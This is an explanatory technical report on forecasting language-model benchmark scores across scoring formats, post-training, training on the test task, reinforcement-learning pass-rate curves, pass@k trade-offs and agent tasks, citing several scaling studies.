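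| Ranked | Statistics on an expert solution | Writing the solutions and one reading of each | Dataset rankings; later scores in the same run |
| Ranked | Early scores and token probabilities | The first 20% of the large run | Later scores in the same run; rankings of runs |
| Exact match | Score | Generating answers | Scores at up to 6.7 times the compute |
| Exact match | Likelihood of the reference answer | One reading of each answer | Score of a 13-billion-parameter model |
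| Chain of thought | Final-answer score | Generating long solutions | Scores at up to 6.7 times the compute, once models succeed on some problems |
| Chain of thought | Likelihood of a worked solution | Writing the solutions and one reading of each | pass@k within one model family; scores of a large model with known checkpoints |
| Chain of thought | Many statistics on an expert solution | The same, plus known scores for some models | Rankings of finished models |
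| Code | Pass rate | Generating programs and running them | Scores at up to 6.7 times the compute; GPT-4's results on selected problems at 1,000 times |
| Code | Likelihood of the reference program | One reading of each program, with nothing to run | Dataset rankings by actual pass rate; score of a 13-billion-parameter model |

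## Do the findings hold for fine-tuned and reasoning models?

Most of the controlled evidence comes from pretrained models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The models people use have had further training, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For math and code, a program often assigns the reward, so training directly targets the result that a benchmark measures.

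### What post-training changes

Models with the same pretraining compute can score very differently after post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* reports that, among the many post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one scored 48% on the hardest MATH problems, while the next best scored 8%. The top model's name begins with "Benchmaxx", so its makers may have trained it specifically to score well on benchmarks.

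Reinforcement learning (RL) also uses compute that the 6ND rule leaves out. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute, and that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1.

The scoring method can also change, because many commercial interfaces return only text or the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Outsiders then can't calculate the likelihood of each option, so they usually ask the model to write the letter of its answer. This makes the test a form of exact match with a chance level of 25%, and extraction errors can affect the score. Outsiders also can't use the likelihood to make a two-stage forecast. The proxy metrics of Patel and colleagues ranked finished reasoning models well, but they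 have the same limitation because they require probabilities from every model ranked.

### Training on the test task

Training a model on the kind of question in a benchmark can raise its score, even if the model never sees the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined how much this affects comparisons between models. They divided 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into those from before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to report practices such as adding instructions and example answers to the pretraining data.

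At the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point, mainly because the older models improved so much.

They also created such gaps on purpose by fine-tuning copies of the older models, which then beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Changing the question format could also create a gap. On ARC-Challenge, newer and older models did equally well in the cloze format, but the newer ones led by 12.0 points when all models had to choose a letter. Switching MMLU from letters to cloze nearly removed the newer models' lead. Much of that lead therefore came from skill with the letter format, which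 Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, like Gu and colleagues before them, distinguish from knowledge of the subjects.

Fine-tuning also moved the point at which scores start to rise. These are the MMLU results for the older models:

| Fine-tuning examples | Compute at which scores leave chance | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 80% |
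| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 95% |

The last column describes a straight-line fit of accuracy against the logarithm of compute. With 64,000 examples, the rise began at about a twenty-third of the original compute, with the same test and metric. Switching to the Brier score did not remove the sharp rise. So much of the apparent emergence on MMLU came from models that hadn't learned how to answer.

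The shift on GSM8K was similar but is harder to interpret, because the fine-tuning data for it contained 200 million tokens of math, which could teach mathematical skills as well as the format.

All these curves were fitted to existing models. Nobody used the fine-tuned small models to forecast a larger one, so the 95% measures how closely the curve fits. The results matter a great deal for any curve that combines models from different developers, but less for studies such as Apple's, in which every model in a series is trained on the same mixture of data.

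### Forecasting a jump before it happens

Fine-tuning can also help with a harder problem, which is to predict when a score will leave chance while every available model is still there. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, noticed that a fine-tuned model starts to succeed at a higher pretraining loss than an untuned one, and that more fine-tuning data moves this point further. They described the score with a flat line that turns upwards once the loss L falls below a threshold E:

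score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

Here A, B, C, k and α are constants. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and fitted both formulas together. They then set D to the small number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a larger model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

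They checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, so this was a test on larger runs. The next table shows how much more compute the earliest successful model took than the most capable model in the fit:

| Benchmark | Distance of the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (is this sentence grammatical?) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

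A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss threshold. This margin is quite lenient, because lowering the loss from 1.8 to 1.7 takes about three times the compute under the exponent of about 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found. The longest forecasts reach only slightly further than that. Many errors were much smaller than 0.1, though. On GSM8K, one forecast was off by slightly more than 0.1, while forecasts from both weaker and stronger models succeeded.

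The method predicts where the rise begins, but Snell and colleagues didn't design it to predict the scores that follow. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 reached much further, but only for problems that the small models sometimes solved.

Snell and colleagues also tested Llama 2 models on the APPS programming problems, where even the largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16%. They predicted that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. No Llama 2 model is that large, so the forecast remains untested, and for code they have shown only that fine-tuning moves the threshold.

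### Predicting one benchmark from others

Public models offer far more data than one laboratory can produce, but their developers differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore measures a model's progress by its scores on common benchmarks instead of its compute.

They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models and used principal component analysis, which looks for a few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. Three combinations explained about 97% of the variation. The first, which alone explained nearly 80%, was roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The other two gave more weight to reasoning and to programming. The forecast for a new task is

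score = σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + b)

where S₁ to S₃ are the model's values on the three combinations, the weights w and the constant b come from the fit, and σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Within a family, these values rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. The slope differs between families. Ten times the compute raised S₁ by 0.52 for Llama 2 and by 0.17 for Pythia.

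The researchers fitted the formula to weaker models and tested it on stronger ones. Their usual dividing line was the compute of Llama 2 7B, which they lowered for arithmetic because too many of the smaller models were already near perfect. The table gives the square root of the mean squared error on the stronger models, in percentage points:

| Task | Forecast from compute | Forecast from other benchmarks |
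|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words (exact match) | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

All four tasks come from earlier lists of emergent abilities. Forecasts based on other benchmarks were much more accurate than those based on compute, but their errors of 6 to 11 points are still large compared with the 1 to 6 points in Apple's single series of models. The comparison is rough, since Apple's averages give less weight to large misses and its team controlled the training. Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in May 2024, before testing them on 20 newer models. They report that the forecasts remained accurate, including for Llama 3.1 405B.

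For math, they tested models on GSM8K with and without written reasoning, and excluded GSM8K from the benchmarks used to compute S₁ to S₃. According to the fitted curves, going from the equivalent of 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP of Llama 2 training raises the score from 7% to 18% without written reasoning, and from 19% to 64% with it.

This method predicts an existing model's score on one test from its scores on others. To forecast the score of a model that hasn't been trained yet, a developer would first have to extrapolate S₁ to S₃ from compute within a model family. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't directly replace ordinary scaling laws for planning pretraining.

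### The best score a budget can buy

*Prescriptive Scaling* accounts for the variation between post-trained models by estimating the score that 98% of models fall below at each level of pretraining compute, rather than the average score. A developer can read this as the score that good post-training has achieved with that much compute. If the paper used the best score instead, a single lucky or contaminated model could determine the curve.

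The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to thousands of models from a public leaderboard, then checked whether it still held for models released in the following months. Here are the estimated limits for 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Benchmark | How the leaderboard scores it | Attainable score | Stable for later models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | Ranked | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | Ranked | 56.3% | Yes |
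| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | Ranked | 53.5% | Yes |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | Ranked | 42.4% | Yes |
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | Written output | 82.8% | Less so |
| MATH, hardest level | Written solution, answer checked | 53.9% | No |

"Stable" means that the share of later models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%, which is not a measure of how closely the curve predicted any one model's score. Knowing the compute helped less than one might expect. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error in this share was 2.2 points for the curve and 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute.

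All the benchmarks scored by ranking the answer options were stable, while the two that require written output drifted. One possible reason is that ranking gives a model no chance to write out its reasoning, so it can't benefit from training that improves written reasoning. In the same data, pretrained models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. The subject could also explain the difference, since developers have put much effort into math. Scoring the same questions both ways would separate the two explanations.

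For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of the increase probably came from longer pretraining, because these comparisons hold the number of parameters constant but not the compute. Even so, a math forecast based on the earliest models would have been far too low.

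These tests cover later models within the range of compute used to fit the curve. They show how well the limit holds over time, but not whether the curve can predict the scores of larger models.

### Pass rates during reinforcement learning

A developer who has started reinforcement learning wants to know how much a longer run would help. Khatri and colleagues used this formula for the pass rate R after RL compute C:

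R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. If B is 2, close to the value in some of the runs, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid. Doubling the compute therefore adds much less late in training, which makes the forecast easier.

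In their largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. When they repeated one training method three times, the estimated ceiling on the pass rate varied by about two points.

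These forecasts cover longer runs of the same model, but not RL on a bigger one. They also depend on the training method, since some methods became unstable and others had lower ceilings. In one comparison, computing the final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

The permitted length of reasoning also changed the curve. When the researchers raised the limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the pass rate rose more slowly at first but had a higher estimated ceiling. Someone comparing pass rates early in training would have chosen the shorter limit, but a curve fitted to the early part of the longer-reasoning run correctly predicted that this run would later take the lead.

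In a training run that mixed math and code, the two pass rates followed separate curves, and the forecasts for both were close to the later results. Pass rates on code can therefore be as predictable as those on math, at least on new problems of the same kind as the training problems.

Scores are harder to forecast on benchmarks from outside the training data. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 math problems, and in a separate run added 5,000 programming problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps and used them to forecast scores up to step 350, at nearly double the compute. The forecasts were reliable for math benchmarks but much less so for coding and planning. Averages over several benchmarks were steadier than single scores.

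They compared the S-shaped formula above with a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Up to step 200, both fitted almost perfectly and were often nearly indistinguishable. After that, the model trained only on math stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on math and code levelled off, as the S-shaped formula predicted. A modest change in the training data therefore changed which formula fitted better, and this was hard to tell from the first 200 steps. Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of the training, that both formulas are good approximations over a short range.

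Performance on benchmarks can also stall while performance on problems like those in training keeps improving. Khatri and colleagues saw this when they used small batches, so that each update to the model drew on fewer problems. When this happens, correctly forecasting the pass rate during training does not help predict the benchmark score.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, at the same RL compute, models with a lower pretraining loss had higher pass rates, and models pretrained on more data improved faster during RL. Its joint formula for pretraining and RL describes runs the researchers had completed, and they then used it to simulate how best to divide a budget between the two stages. For a forecast of a much larger model to succeed, both parts of the formula would have to hold at once. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*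 (2026) notes that there are few studies of how RL scales, and that those on language models track quantities specific to one setting, such as the pass rate on a particular dataset.

### Better first attempts, fewer problems solved

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt per problem (pass@1) but lower it when it gets many. Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 45%, but its average pass@1024, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts, falls from almost 100% to 50%.

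This was the most common pattern Cheng and colleagues found, especially in math, but there were exceptions. On BoxNet, a planning task, RL on math problems raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, pass@1024 rose or fell depending on whether the training included code.

The researchers compared 16 solutions from before RL with 16 from after it on each of 240 questions. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used an approach that hadn't appeared among the earlier 16.

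Guessing complicates the math results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A pretrained model whose answers are more scattered could therefore score higher on pass@1024 without being able to solve more problems.

A formula for pass@k fitted to pretrained models, such as Pythia, can't be applied unchanged to the same models after RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* suggests that RL compute contributes more directly to pass@1, while pass@k remains more sensitive to the scale of pretraining.

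### Agent tasks

An agent works on a task over many steps, such as searching files and running commands, and a program often checks only the final result. As with a long written answer, small gains at each step can add up to a large gain in the score.

Ruan and colleagues tested their method on two collections of agent tasks. They fitted it to weaker models, then predicted the agent scores of the top 10% of models from those models' results on ordinary benchmarks. On AgentBench, where the held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2, the typical error was about 1.5 points. On AgentBoard, where GPT-4 was the only held-out model, the error was about 6 points. Scores on HumanEval had the largest weight in both forecasts.

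The forecasts were tested on only one or two held-out models, and both benchmarks combine many tasks, which tends to make scores smoother. The forecasts also needed GPT-4's scores on other tests, so nobody could have made them before OpenAI trained it. An agent's score also depends on its scaffold. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose after Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, and a forecast based only on the model's abilities would have missed that rise.
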